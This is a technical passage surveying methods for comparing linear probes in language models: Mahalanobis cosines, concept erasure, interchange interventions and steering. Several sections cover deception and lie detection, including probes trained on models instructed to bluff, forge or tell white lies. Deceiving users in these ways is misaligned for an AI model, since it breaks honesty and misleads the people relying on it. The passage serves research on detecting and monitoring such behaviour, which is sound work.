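A noisy dimension can dominate the class differences, so comparing them isn't automatically safer. Suppose the differences are δ_A = (3, 2, 0) and δ_B = (3, 0, 2), with noise variances of 100, 1 and 1. Their Euclidean cosine is 0.69, mostly because of the first dimension, where the class means are only 0.3 standard deviations apart. The useful signal is in the second dimension for A and the third for B, so a Fisher probe trained on A scores 0.51 on B.

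### What counts as a small cosine?

In a space with *d* dimensions, the cosine between two random directions averages zero and has a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, as *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* shows. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 8,192 dimensions, the standard deviation is about 0.011. A cosine of 0.10 would be about nine standard deviations above zero, so an overlap can be highly statistically significant and still very small.

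The 1/√*d* baseline is too low for directions estimated from activations, because activations don't spread evenly over the whole space. If the labels were random, the difference between the class means would lie mostly along the dimensions with the most variance. If the variance were spread evenly over 100 dimensions and negligible elsewhere, the cosines between such differences would have a standard deviation of about 0.1. Training probes on shuffled labels gives a more realistic baseline.

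The highest cosine to expect may also be far below 1. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* split datasets into halves of 54 to 150 examples and trained a probe on each half. On four tasks, the two difference-of-means directions had cosines between 0.78 and 0.97. With a strong correction for noise, the cosines were below 0.2, even though both probes came from the same dataset and labels. So a cosine of 0.15 between corrected probes from two different datasets could be about as high as can be expected.

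The paper adjusts for this unreliability by dividing the cosine between two sets of probes by the geometric mean of their split-half cosines. If the split-half cosines were 0.16 and 0.09, for example, their geometric mean would be 0.12, and an observed cosine of 0.12 would become 1. With split-half cosines this low, the adjusted value is very uncertain, so it makes sense to report the original cosines too.

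### Weighting by the target data

The Mahalanobis cosine takes the variation in the target dataset into account. Let *T* be the covariance of all the target's activations, with both classes together. Then

cos_T(*u*, *v*) = *u*ᵀ*Tv* / √(*u*ᵀ*Tu* · *v*ᵀ*Tv*).

The numerator is the covariance between the two probes' scores, *u·x* and *v·x*, and each term under the root is the variance of one probe's scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the ordinary correlation between the two probes' scores on the target's texts. It is 0.99 in the first example above, where both probes did well, and 0.17 in the second, where one did well and the other poorly.

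Because *T* comes from the target, each pair of datasets has two Mahalanobis cosines, one for transfer in each direction. Rescaling a dimension of the activations doesn't affect either of them, but it generally changes the Euclidean cosine. If one dimension becomes ten times larger, its weight can become ten times smaller without changing the probe's scores.

The cosine between probe directions is weighted by the covariance Σ, whereas the cosine between class differences is weighted by its inverse, Σ⁻¹. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) computes a "whitened cosine" with the inverse covariance, which is appropriate for differences between activations but would increase the influence of low-variance dimensions if applied to probe weights. For two Fisher directions computed with the same Σ, weighting the probe directions by Σ gives the same number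 as weighting the class differences by Σ⁻¹.

In February 2026, Ying and colleagues used the Mahalanobis cosine to explain their transfer matrix for truth and lying. In Llama 3.3 70B, the Euclidean cosines were near zero for most pairs of datasets, including one pair where the probe transferred well (definitional to empirical statements, AUROC 0.99) and one where it transferred poorly (sycophancy to definitional statements, AUROC 0.60). The Mahalanobis cosines distinguished the two cases. A linear fit to the Mahalanobis cosines explained 98 per cent of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56 per cent for the Euclidean cosines. Ying and colleagues attribute the gap to thousands of dimensions that contribute to the Euclidean cosine although the data hardly vary along them.

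In a June follow-up, Ying and colleagues extended the comparison to other models and topics. The table gives the R² of a straight-line fit to transfer AUROC.

| Datasets | Model | Mahalanobis cosine | Euclidean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth and lying | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Truth and lying | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Truth and lying | Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.994 | 0.656 |
| Gender of an author or person | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.976 | 0.723 |
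| General language tasks | Llama 3.3 70B | 0.936 | 0.057 |

Three other layers of the largest model gave similar results for truth and lying. Ying and colleagues also tried a simpler version that used each dimension's variance but ignored correlations between dimensions, and its R² on the general language tasks was 0.002. Downweighting dimensions that hardly vary is therefore not enough, because noise in different dimensions can cancel or add up.

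### Why the relation is nearly a straight line

The June paper proves why the relation is so close. Suppose the target's classes are balanced and *v* is the target's Fisher direction, which has the highest possible signal-to-noise ratio, *z*. The source probe *u* has ratio *s*. Suppose also that both probes are scaled so that their scores have variance 1 within each class.

The gap between the class means adds to the variance over the whole dataset, making it 1 + *s*²/4 for *u* and 1 + *z*²/4 for *v*. Within a class, the covariance between the two scores is *s*/*z*, and the gaps between the classes add *sz*/4. Dividing the total covariance by the two standard deviations gives the theorem:

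cos_T(*u*, *v*) = (*s*/*z*) √[(1 + *z*²/4) / (1 + *s*²/4)].

When *z* is large, this approaches

*s* / √(4 + *s*²).

AUROC also depends only on *s*. It equals Φ(*s*/√2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Both quantities rise steeply around *s* = 0 and level off as *s* grows, so plotting one against the other removes most of the curvature. The slope at *s* = 0 is 1/√π, or about 0.564. The last column below gives the AUROC predicted by a straight line with this slope.

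| *s* | Mahalanobis cosine, large *z* | AUROC | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.998 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 1.000 | 1.04 |

The line fits well up to a cosine of about 0.85. Above that, AUROC is already near its maximum and can barely rise as the cosine increases.

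Ying and colleagues identify four conditions under which the line fits less well. They tested the first two on real activations and the other two on simulated data:

| Condition | What happens | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Σ, the within-class covariance, replaces *T* | The relation becomes S-shaped | 0.83 |
| The reference is a difference-of-means probe | The theorem no longer applies | 0.79 |
| The target's signal is weak (*z* from 0.1 to 2) | Each target has its own slope | 0.67 |
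| The classes are unbalanced | The slope becomes steeper | 0.84 |

With Σ in place of *T*, the cosine is exactly *s*/*z*, the fraction of the target's best signal-to-noise ratio that the source probe achieves. This cosine fits a straight line poorly but is arguably more useful. In the earlier example with class differences (2, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 2), the cosine is 0.5 with Σ and 0.71 with *T*.

When the target dataset has a weak signal, a probe can have a high cosine and still score low. If *z* = 1, a probe with a Mahalanobis cosine of 1 scores only 0.76, the highest score any linear probe could get on that dataset.

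Imbalance matters for detectors of rare events such as lies. If one example in fifty is positive and *z* is large, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 has a cosine of 0.27, compared with 0.71 in a balanced dataset. Someone who applied the line for balanced data to a cosine of 0.27 would predict an AUROC of only 0.65.

### Is it a second piece of evidence?

Transfer and the Mahalanobis cosine are nearly the same measurement, so a paper that reports high values for both has little more evidence that its probes found the same concept than a paper that reports only one. The limit *s*/√(4 + *s*²) is also the correlation between the source probe's scores and the target's labels. If the target's own probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its scores are almost a copy of the labels, so correlating the two probes' scores is nearly the same as testing how well the source probe predicts the labels.

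This seems to have been the case in the June experiments. Ying and colleagues used one half of each target dataset to train the reference probe and compute the cosine, and the other half to measure the AUROC. On the training half, *z* was above 20 for every dataset. Much of this separation is probably due to overfitting, because each half contained at most about 2,000 examples and the largest model has 8,192 dimensions. Probes scored above 0.95 on their own datasets, but an AUROC of 0.95 requires an *s* of only 2.3. The near-perfect line therefore relates a probe's correlation with the labels in one half to its ranking of the examples in the other.

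The theorem still explains why transfer succeeds between probes whose weights look unrelated, and the close fit supports the bell-curve account of AUROC. But it doesn't help predict transfer before anyone has labelled the target data, because training the reference probe requires those labels. Ying and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest finding the reference with an unsupervised method, such as the one by Burns and colleagues.

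The Mahalanobis cosine also can't rule out a confounder. Suppose that truth raises the first coordinate by 6, likelihood raises the second by 6, and the two always occur together in the target dataset. Suppose also that the noise in each coordinate is independent with variance 1. A probe that uses only truth, (1, 0), and one that uses only likelihood, (0, 1), then have a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.90, because both separate the classes. Their Euclidean cosine is 0, which better reflects that they use different features.

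Correlating the scores separately within each class would also show the difference. In this example, the two probes' scores are unrelated among true statements. If two probes give their highest scores to the same true statements, they have more in common than the label, but the shared factor could still be likelihood.

### Choosing a geometry for the whole model

The Mahalanobis cosine uses a different covariance for each target. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) looked for one geometry that would suit a whole model. A language model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the dot product of its final activation and a vector for that word. If we stretched the space of activations and applied the inverse stretch to the word vectors, every dot product would stay the same. The model would make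 the same predictions, but the angles between its word vectors would change. Training depends only on the predictions, so it gives us no reason to treat the Euclidean angle as the correct one.

Park and colleagues instead begin with pairs of concepts that can vary freely, such as whether a word is English or French and whether it refers to a man or a woman. They call an inner product causal if it puts the directions for such concepts at right angles. To estimate one, they assume that a random word's values on the two concepts are independent, which leads them to weight by the inverse covariance of the word vectors. More than one inner product fits these assumptions, and they choose the simplest. Under that inner product, the direction for measuring a concept is the same as the direction for changing it, although the two generally differ in the original coordinates.

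*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that this weighting makes almost everything nearly perpendicular. It found the same pattern for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, for nonsense categories that grouped toasters with penguins, and for word vectors from an untrained model. A cosine near zero in this geometry is therefore weak evidence that a model separates two concepts. The method also requires concepts that a pair of single words can express, like "king" and "queen", and it isn't clear how to express truthfulness this way.

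Rescaling the activations before measuring angles can reverse a conclusion. *Factorized Representations of Concurrent Temporal Variables in Pretrained Language Models* (2026) compared the planes in which models encode two time-related variables. The planes partly overlapped, mainly along one direction with about five times the variance of a random direction. After the experimenters rescaled the activations to even out the within-class noise, the angle between the planes was in the range expected for unrelated subspaces.

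*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) traces such ambiguity to the hypothesis itself, which it treats as a family of claims that models represent concepts as directions. These claims differ in what they count as the same representation. If stretching the space makes no real difference, the Euclidean cosine isn't a fact about the model. Inside the network, however, most language models divide an activation by its overall size before the next layer uses it. Some stretches would therefore change the computation, so Euclidean lengths may have some significance there.

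### Correlations between deception probes

Researchers can also correlate the scores of several probes on a common set of texts. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues did this with Gemma 2 9B in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026). They trained each probe on the same kind of factual statements and varied only the system prompt, which told the model to be honest or to deceive in a particular way. They tested sixteen types of deception, including bluffing, forgery and white lies, and added seven control prompts for harmless behaviour such as joking.

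Natarajan and colleagues then computed the correlation between every pair of probes over ten deception datasets and sorted the probes into five clusters. Correlations averaged 0.85 in a cluster that included evasion, exaggeration, forgery and white lies, and 0.53 in one that included bluffing, concealment and overt lies. The counterfeiting probe was in a cluster by itself. They conclude that the sixteen prompts access fewer than sixteen directions for deceptive intent.

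Another result supports some overlap. On test scenarios written for each type of deception, the matching probe was among the best three for only eight of the sixteen types. Probes for other types often did as well or better.

But the correlations show only that the probes respond to similar things, which may not be deceptive intent. The control probes formed a cluster of their own, with correlations of 0.47 to 0.84, although their prompts didn't involve deception. Pooling ten datasets can also create a correlation through differences in style. Suppose two probes' scores are unrelated within every dataset, but half of the texts are in a style that raises both scores by three standard deviations. The correlation over the pooled texts would be 0.69. Computing the correlation within each dataset and class would remove this effect.

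### Probes carried from one model to another

*Train Once, Transfer Where?* transfers a probe from one model to another by rotating the probe's direction to fit the second model's activations. It computes the rotation from 600 neutral sentences run through both models. This tests whether the two models arrange the relevant information similarly, not whether probes from two datasets found the same concept.

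On a set of mathematics problems, the rotated probes transferred well despite a small cosine. Their cosine with the target models' own probes was about 0.13, yet they kept about 95 per cent of those probes' advantage over chance.

The paper also found that matching the models' activations more closely can make transfer worse. Adjusting for the covariance before rotating raised the average cosine between matched activations from 0.60 to 0.68 but lowered the median transfer AUROC from 0.88 to 0.85. More flexible maps had the same problem, because they reconstructed neutral text accurately by fitting the directions with the most variance and shrinking the others. With 20,000 sentences, the top quarter of directions contained 97 per cent of the variance in neutral text, but 40 per cent of the mathematics probe's squared length lay in the remaining directions.

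## Erasure and intervention as tests of sameness

The angle between two probe directions doesn't show whether the model uses either of them, or whether the datasets share another direction that both probes missed. To find out, researchers have to change the activations. They can erase what predicts the label in one dataset and check whether the label is still readable in another. They can also move activations along a probe direction while the model runs and check whether its answers change.

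### Two ways to erase a label

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which Ravfogel and colleagues introduced in 2020, alternates between training and removal. A researcher trains a linear probe to predict the label, then removes each activation's component along the probe direction *w*:

*x*′ = *x* − (*w·x*)*w*/|*w*|²

Every activation now scores zero on that probe. A new probe may find another direction that predicts the label, so the researcher removes that one too and repeats the process until new probes do no better than chance.

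One round of erasure is often not enough, because a probe direction may not be parallel to the class difference. In the earlier example with δ = (2, 1) and noise variances of 1 and 4, logistic regression finds the direction (2, 0.25) and scores 0.93. Removing that direction leaves a class difference of (−0.09, 0.74), and a new probe scores 0.60. A second round would remove the only remaining dimension and everything else it contained.

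Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which Belrose and colleagues published in 2023, needs only one step. If both classes have the same mean activation, no linear probe can predict the label better than a constant guess, so it is enough to make the means equal. For a yes-or-no label, let *f* be the Fisher direction and μ the overall mean. LEACE then computes

*x*′ = *x* − [*f*·(*x* − μ) / (*f*·δ)] δ.

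If half the statements are true, the true statements have mean activation μ + δ/2. At that mean, the fraction in brackets is 1/2, so the formula subtracts δ/2 and leaves μ. The mean for false statements also moves to μ. A probe direction determines how far each activation moves, but the movement is along the class difference δ. Of all the linear ways to equalize the means, this one changes the activations least on average. A nonlinear classifier may still be able to recover the label.

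### Erasing in one dataset and retraining on another

To compare two datasets, a researcher fits the eraser on dataset A, applies it to the activations of dataset B, and trains a new probe on the result. If the new probe fails, the eraser removed everything that linearly predicted the label in B. If it succeeds, the eraser left some information about the label in B's activations.

With noise of variance 1 in every direction, we can calculate the result. The eraser removes the part of δ_B that is parallel to δ_A, which is exactly the part that a difference-of-means probe from A uses. By Pythagoras' theorem, the signal-to-noise ratios satisfy

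*s*²(B's own probe) = *s*²(transfer from A to B) + *s*²(B's probe after erasure).

The table applies this to a target whose own probe scores 0.98.

| Cosine between δ_A and δ_B | Transfer from A to B | New probe on B after erasing A's label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| 0.9 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

A complete loss of performance after erasure is therefore strong evidence that the class differences are parallel. A high score is only weak evidence that they differ, especially when the signal is strong. If B's signal-to-noise ratio is 6 and the cosine is 0.8, the new probe still scores 0.99. In this simple setting the test adds nothing to the transfer matrix, since the score after erasure can be calculated from B's own score and the transfer score. Real activations have uneven noise, so the scores are less closely related. A transferred probe can then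 fail simply because its direction is fitted to the noise in A, a problem that retraining on B avoids.

Like good transfer, a complete loss of performance after erasure doesn't identify the property that the datasets share. Suppose the first coordinate carries truth, the second carries likelihood, and the difference between the classes is (0, 3) in both datasets. Erasing whatever predicts "true" in A then lowers B's probe to 0.50, although the erasure removes only likelihood.

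Erasing the suspected confounder directly can also mislead. If true statements are also more likely, with a class difference of δ = (2, 2), fitting a likelihood eraser on that dataset removes the whole difference, including truth. The eraser needs training data in which likelihood varies but truth does not, such as Marks and Tegmark's neutral text with likely and unlikely endings. If only the second coordinate differs in that text, the eraser leaves a class difference of (2, 0) in the factual dataset, and a new probe scores 0.92. Two truth probes that still transferred to each other after this erasure would have to share something other than likelihood.

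### General and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues used both methods on their collection of truth and lying datasets. They began with a staged version of INLP. They trained a probe on all the domains together, removed its direction, and repeated this five times. They then removed directions that worked for smaller groups of domains, and finally ran INLP on each domain separately. According to the main text, they removed 14 directions before the final stage, but an appendix lists 22.

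The first general direction classified every domain with an accuracy of at least 0.85. At the end of the procedure, directions trained on one domain were still accurate on that domain but mostly close to chance on the others. These results are the main evidence for the claim that general and specific directions coexist.

The high accuracy within each domain shows that the general directions did not contain everything that predicted the label. The poor transfer, however, is partly a result of the erasure procedure. If we erase the average class difference of several equally large datasets, their remaining class differences must add up to zero, so the dot products between them are negative on average. Probes trained on what remains therefore can't transfer above chance on average, no matter how similar the original datasets were.

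Five accurate general directions don't imply five general representations of truth either. If a dataset has a single class difference of (3, 3) and noise variances of 0.1 and 1, INLP with a Fisher probe finds a direction that scores 1.00 and then a perpendicular one that scores 0.97, both from that same difference. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that INLP is not an ideal eraser and say they chose it because it yields many perpendicular directions.

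In their other experiment, they used LEACE to erase one of the five kinds of truth, retrained probes on every domain, and computed the transfer matrix again. Probes for the erased kind fell to chance. The other probes still did almost perfectly on their own domains, but they now transferred well to some domains and failed completely on others. This is evidence that some directions have intermediate generality. If a probe trained on domain A still transfers to B but no longer to C, then A and B share something that LEACE did not remove.

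Ying and colleagues also tried to infer how many domains share each part of the representation. The model they fitted to the transfer scores from before and after erasure assigned the largest shares to subspaces common to three to six domains, rather than to one common to all. However, they assumed that erasing a domain removes every subspace it belongs to, but LEACE removes only one dimension for a yes-or-no label.

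In the earlier pair of examples, either all three datasets share one coordinate or each pair shares a different one. In both cases, erasing the third dataset's label lowers transfer between the other two from 0.84 to 0.72. Cross-erasure therefore can't distinguish a component shared by all three datasets from separate components shared by each pair, at least when the noise is even.

### Swapping one component

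Erasure on stored activations shows what a probe can read from them. To learn what the model uses, a researcher has to run the rest of the model on the changed activations.

Take two statements from dataset B, one true and one false, which are otherwise as similar as possible. Let *h* be the activation for the true statement and *h*_other the activation for the false one, at the same layer and token. To test the probe direction *w* from dataset A, replace *h* with

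*h*′ = *h* + [*w*·(*h*_other − *h*)]*w*/|*w*|².

This gives the true statement the false statement's score on A's probe and leaves everything at right angles to *w* unchanged. For example, if *w* = (3, 4), *h* = (1, 2) and *h*_other = (4, 3), the probe scores are 11 and 24. The formula gives *h*′ = (2.56, 4.08), which also scores 24.

The model then finishes its computation from *h*′, and the researcher records how much its preference for answering "true" over "false" has changed. The researcher divides this change by the difference between the model's normal preferences on the two statements. A value of 0 means that the swap did not change the preference, and 1 means that the model's preference on the true statement now matches its normal preference on the false one.

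That number needs several comparisons:

- *B's own direction* shows how large an effect one direction can have on this dataset.
- *The whole activation* shows how much of the answer depends on this layer and token at all.
- *A swap between two true statements* should leave the answer alone.
- *Random directions* show how easily the answer changes when the activation moves in an arbitrary direction.

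For a fair comparison, the random directions must move the activation as far as the real one does. Swapping the component along a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional space would hardly move the activation, because two statements differ very little along most directions. We instead calculate the distance |*w*·(*h*_other − *h*)|/|*w*| for the real direction and move the activation that far along a random one.

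Repeating the test for every pair of datasets gives a matrix of causal effects, with the source of the direction in the rows and the dataset in which we intervene in the columns. It can look quite different from the transfer matrix. Suppose that the model's preference for "true" depends on a weighted sum *g·h* of the activation. The average effect of a swap is then

(*g·w*)(*w*·δ_B) / (|*w*|² *g*·δ_B).

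The factor *w*·δ_B measures how well A's direction separates the classes in B, and this separation also determines the transfer score. The factor *g·w* measures how strongly the model responds to that direction. If either factor is zero, the swap has no effect.

Take the class differences δ_A = (2, 2, 0) and δ_B = (2, 0, 2) again, and suppose that the model responds equally to the first two coordinates and ignores the third, so that *g* = (1, 1, 0). With difference-of-means directions, the causal matrix is:

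| Direction from ↓ / Intervention in → | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **B** | 0.25 | 1.00 |

Transfer is 0.84 both ways, but A's direction has the full effect in B, while B's direction has only a quarter of the effect in A. B's direction lacks the second coordinate, which accounts for half of the model's response in A, and half of its movement is along a coordinate that has no effect on the model's response.

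### Interchange interventions

Geiger and colleagues gave such swaps a formal basis in 2021 with a framework called causal abstraction. A researcher first writes a simple algorithm that the network might be carrying out. For true and false statements, the algorithm could set a variable *T* to "yes" if the statement is true and "no" otherwise, then answer according to *T*. The researcher also proposes where the network stores *T*, for instance in the component of a certain activation along *w*.

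An interchange intervention tests this proposal with two inputs. The researcher runs the network on one input, the base, but replaces the value of the component that is supposed to store *T* with its value from a run on the other input. Making the same change in the algorithm gives the predicted answer. If the base is true and the other statement is false, the network should now answer "false". If both are true, its answer should stay the same. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs for which the network's answer matches the algorithm's.

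To test whether two datasets share a variable, a researcher can copy the component from an input in one dataset into the model's run on an input from the other. If the model stores truth in the same place for both datasets, copying the component from "The city of Paris is in Poland" should make it reject a correct Spanish translation. This is a stricter test than swapping components within the Spanish dataset, because a given value must mean the same thing in both datasets. A difference in style could shift all the values and make the swap fail, so it makes sense to subtract each dataset's mean first.

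The algorithm can also include other uses of *T*, such as counting how many statements in a list are true. If an intervention changes the answer to a direct question but not the count, it has not changed everything that depends on truth. Like transfer tests, interchange interventions can't distinguish truth from likelihood unless the examples include some unlikely true statements or likely false ones.

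### Steering with truth directions

Marks and Tegmark measured an early version of one column of a causal matrix. They took directions from five training sets and tested them on statements about Spanish vocabulary, prompting the model to follow each statement with TRUE or FALSE. They added the direction to the activations of false statements and subtracted it from those of true ones, instead of swapping a component between two statements. The table gives the effects of their difference-of-means directions, on the same scale from 0 to 1.

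| Direction trained on | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.89 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Directions learned from cities or number comparisons can change how a model judges Spanish translations, which is evidence of a shared role. But a direction learned from text that was neither true nor false also had a sizeable effect. Marks and Tegmark suggest that this may be because truth and likelihood are closely correlated in the Spanish dataset. The table doesn't include random directions or a direction trained on the Spanish statements themselves.

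Probes that classified better sometimes had a smaller effect. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made the probes more accurate on Spanish vocabulary. But in the 13B model, the effect of the difference-of-means direction fell from 0.71 to 0.26 in one case and from 0.79 to 0.53 in the other.

Logistic regression produced much weaker interventions in the 13B model, with effects of 0.13 and 0.19 for the cities direction. This may be partly because the added vectors were shorter. Marks and Tegmark scaled each direction so that adding it to the mean activation for false training statements would give the same probe output as the mean activation for true ones. The resulting vector is δ itself for a difference-of-means probe, but for any other probe its length is |δ| times the cosine of the angle between *w* and δ. A logistic direction 63 degrees from δ would therefore move activations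 less than half as far.

Ying and colleagues later compared general and domain-specific directions on questions from SimpleQA. They paired each correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the difference between the log probabilities that Llama 3.1 8B assigned to the two. They then added a fixed multiple of each direction from their staged INLP procedure at layer 15. The 14 domain-specific directions raised the difference by 0.05 on average, which increases the ratio of the two probabilities by about 5 per cent. The general direction lowered the difference by 0.07, which decreases the ratio by about 7 per cent.

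They offer two explanations. The first is that most of the specific directions came from factual knowledge, which is what SimpleQA tests, whereas the general direction also includes variation related to sycophancy. Consistent with this, the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The second is that, if the general direction is a superposition of specific ones, perhaps only the specific ones influence the model's answers. In that case, the general direction could be used to monitor a model but not to steer it.

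The effects were largest, at about +0.10 and −0.11, where the model already strongly favoured the correct answer, and minimal where it favoured the wrong one. The helpful directions mostly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, but the wrong one more so.

The specific directions scored close to chance as classifiers outside their own domains, yet most of them improved the model's answers to questions on a wide range of subjects. If their average effect is real, directions that are specific as classifiers can still affect the model's answers more broadly. But Ying and colleagues don't report results for random directions, and the changes are small, so we can't tell how much of the improvement depended on the directions representing truth.

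### Which part of an emotion moves?

Keeman had a model classify the emotion in scenes that convey one without emotion words. Just before the model's answer, Keeman replaced the whole activation with one from a description that names an emotion. When both texts conveyed the same emotion, the patch succeeded in 75 to 87.5 per cent of cases at the best layers. When they conveyed different emotions, such as rage in the description and grief in the scene, it succeeded every time.

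Keeman concludes that the patch carries a signal of emotional salience, roughly "this text is emotionally significant", rather than a particular emotion. On this interpretation, the stronger signal helps the model recognize the scene's own emotion, whatever emotion the patch came from. The two kinds of text would then share a representation of salience, even though the probes' labels named eight emotions.

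The definition of success makes this conclusion doubtful. Keeman describes a patch as successful if the model's prediction shifts towards the emotion of the text that supplied the activation. If an activation from a rage text is patched into a grief text, success therefore means that the prediction moved towards rage, so the patch carried the category. The salience interpretation requires the model to answer "grief" instead. Counting how often the model named each text's emotion would show which interpretation is right.

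The choice of layer also matters. In the last layer, the answer depends only on the final token's activation, so replacing that whole activation would reproduce the other text's answer even if the two kinds of text don't share a representation. In Llama 8B, the best layer for different emotions was the 26th of 32. The samples were also small, with 8 pairs for matching emotions and 17 for different ones. Swapping only the component along a probe direction would better test whether the probes found a shared signal.

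### Readable but unused

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) gives an example from networks that count objects in images. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the activations for the objects, but patching those activations no longer changed the prediction. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, yet patching changed the prediction. A transfer matrix computed at the final layer would have described information the network no longer used.

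A probe can succeed at layers where intervention has less effect, or none. For Chameleon-7B, a model trained on both text and images, *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe with access to the whole activation distinguished two tasks perfectly at every layer, because the tasks used different vocabulary. But intervening along a single direction had its largest effect at layer 5. In another model, BAGEL, a direction was readable in some layers but had no causal effect.

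Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied the general truth direction from *Truth is Universal* in Gemma 2 9B. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively. The direction separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98, and removing it changed 18.1 per cent of the model's answers. The direction therefore has some effect on the answers, but a much smaller one than one might expect from the AUROC.

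To see which part of the direction mattered, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Removing the 16 features most closely aligned with the probe direction changed 6.8 per cent of answers. Removing 16 features that were aligned with the probe and also estimated to strongly influence the answer changed 12.1 per cent. Removing 16 random features changed 0.7 per cent, but this baseline is easy to beat because a random feature is usually inactive, so removing it changes almost nothing.

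Two truth probes could transfer well across datasets because both rely on features that the model hardly uses for its answer. Intervening along their directions could also have similar effects because of a few influential features that contribute little to either probe's score.

A swap is easier to interpret than a removal. In a test with 800 statements, removing the 16 influential features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40 to 33 per cent. The removal pushed the model towards "False" whether or not the statement was true. Swapping components between true and false statements pushes half of the activations each way, so a general preference for "False" can't be mistaken for an effect of truth.

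If an intervention has no effect, it may simply have failed. In *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, Marín (2026) added either the right or the wrong one-token answer to 300 questions about finance, medicine and transport. Probes for the difference between right and wrong answers transferred fairly well between finance and medicine (final-layer AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.96), but less well to or from transport (0.52 to 0.74). Marín then replaced activations from the wrong-answer run with those from the right-answer run, one layer at a time. This did not reliably restore the model's preference for the right answer at any layer in LLaMA-2 13B or Mistral 7B, which Marín regards as consistent with processing spread over many layers.

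But these models process text from left to right, so the two runs are identical up to the added answer. Replacing the entire activation at that last token should therefore reproduce the right-answer run exactly, at any layer. An effect near zero suggests that the replacement did not work as described. A third model, StableLM-2, recovered at every layer, and Marín excluded it as an artefact, partly on the grounds that a valid patch couldn't restore the answer from the first layer. A working patch should fully restore it there, although recovery of 138 per cent on some questions indicates an error. Without a replacement known to work, the null result isn't evidence about how the model stores the distinction.

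### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda warned in 2023 that swapping one component can change a model's answer through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Suppose that truth changes the first coordinate, which later layers ignore. The second coordinate is the same for every statement, but later layers would respond if it changed:

δ = (2, 0), *g* = (0, 1).

Swapping the component along *w* = (1, 1) gives a different result from swapping the whole activation. The statements differ by 2 on the first coordinate, so the formula moves the activation by (1, 1), and the second coordinate changes the output by 1. Swapping the whole activation leaves both the second coordinate and the output unchanged. The swap along *w* changes the output only because it transfers the label difference from a coordinate the model ignores to one that is normally dormant. This effect could be mistaken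 for evidence that the model stores truth along *w*.

Something similar happened in the causal matrix above. A's direction had the full effect in B, but only half of that effect came from the first coordinate, which the datasets share. The other half came from the second coordinate, where true and false statements in B don't differ. Comparing the movement (1, 1, 0) with B's class difference (2, 0, 2) exposes this problem. Swapping the whole activation wouldn't, because that also has an effect.

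Wu, Geiger and colleagues replied in 2024 that the definition of an illusion was too broad, because it also applies to explanations that most people would find intuitive and correct. They attributed the illusions that Makelov and colleagues had found in real models to how that team trained and evaluated its interventions. The dispute is mainly about how to classify such cases and how often they occur. The arithmetic above doesn't depend on either question, so a large effect from another dataset's direction is still better evidence of a shared role if the swap changes activations only in ways that they already vary across the target dataset's own statements.

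### Different directions with the same effect

Two directions can be far apart and still have the same effect, as in the earlier example where they differed only in a dimension that later layers ignored. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, put this argument in general form. For small changes, steering with a vector *v* alters the outputs by *Jv*, where the matrix *J* records how strongly each output responds to each number in the activation. If *v*₀ is a direction that the outputs ignore, then *Jv*₀ = 0 and

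*J*(*v* + *v*₀) = *Jv* + *Jv*₀ = *Jv*.

We can therefore add any amount of *v*₀ without changing what the model does, so we can't determine which of these vectors is the real one by testing its outputs. The argument is exact only if *v*₀ has no effect on any of the prompts, since *J* depends on the activation.

Their experiments support this less strongly. They added random vectors perpendicular to a steering vector in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B, and classifiers rated traits such as politeness about the same in the resulting text. But the raw outputs did change, in ways the classifiers didn't measure. In Qwen, a perpendicular vector as long as the steering vector changed the outputs about as much as the steering vector did.

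Mutually perpendicular vectors can also produce the same behaviour. Researchers have found hundreds that each make a small chat model respond in programming code. One possible explanation is that every vector has a small component along a single effective direction. Let *d* be that direction, with length 1, and suppose that the behaviour depends only on *v·d*. In a space with at least 100 dimensions, we can choose 100 mutually perpendicular vectors with *v·d* = 1. All of them have the same effect as *d*, but each is about ten times as long, because only a tenth of its length lies along *d*.

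A longer steering vector can make up for a small overlap, so steering experiments should compare effects at equal lengths, and at several lengths in case the response isn't linear. Component swaps avoid this problem because the two statements determine how far the activation moves.
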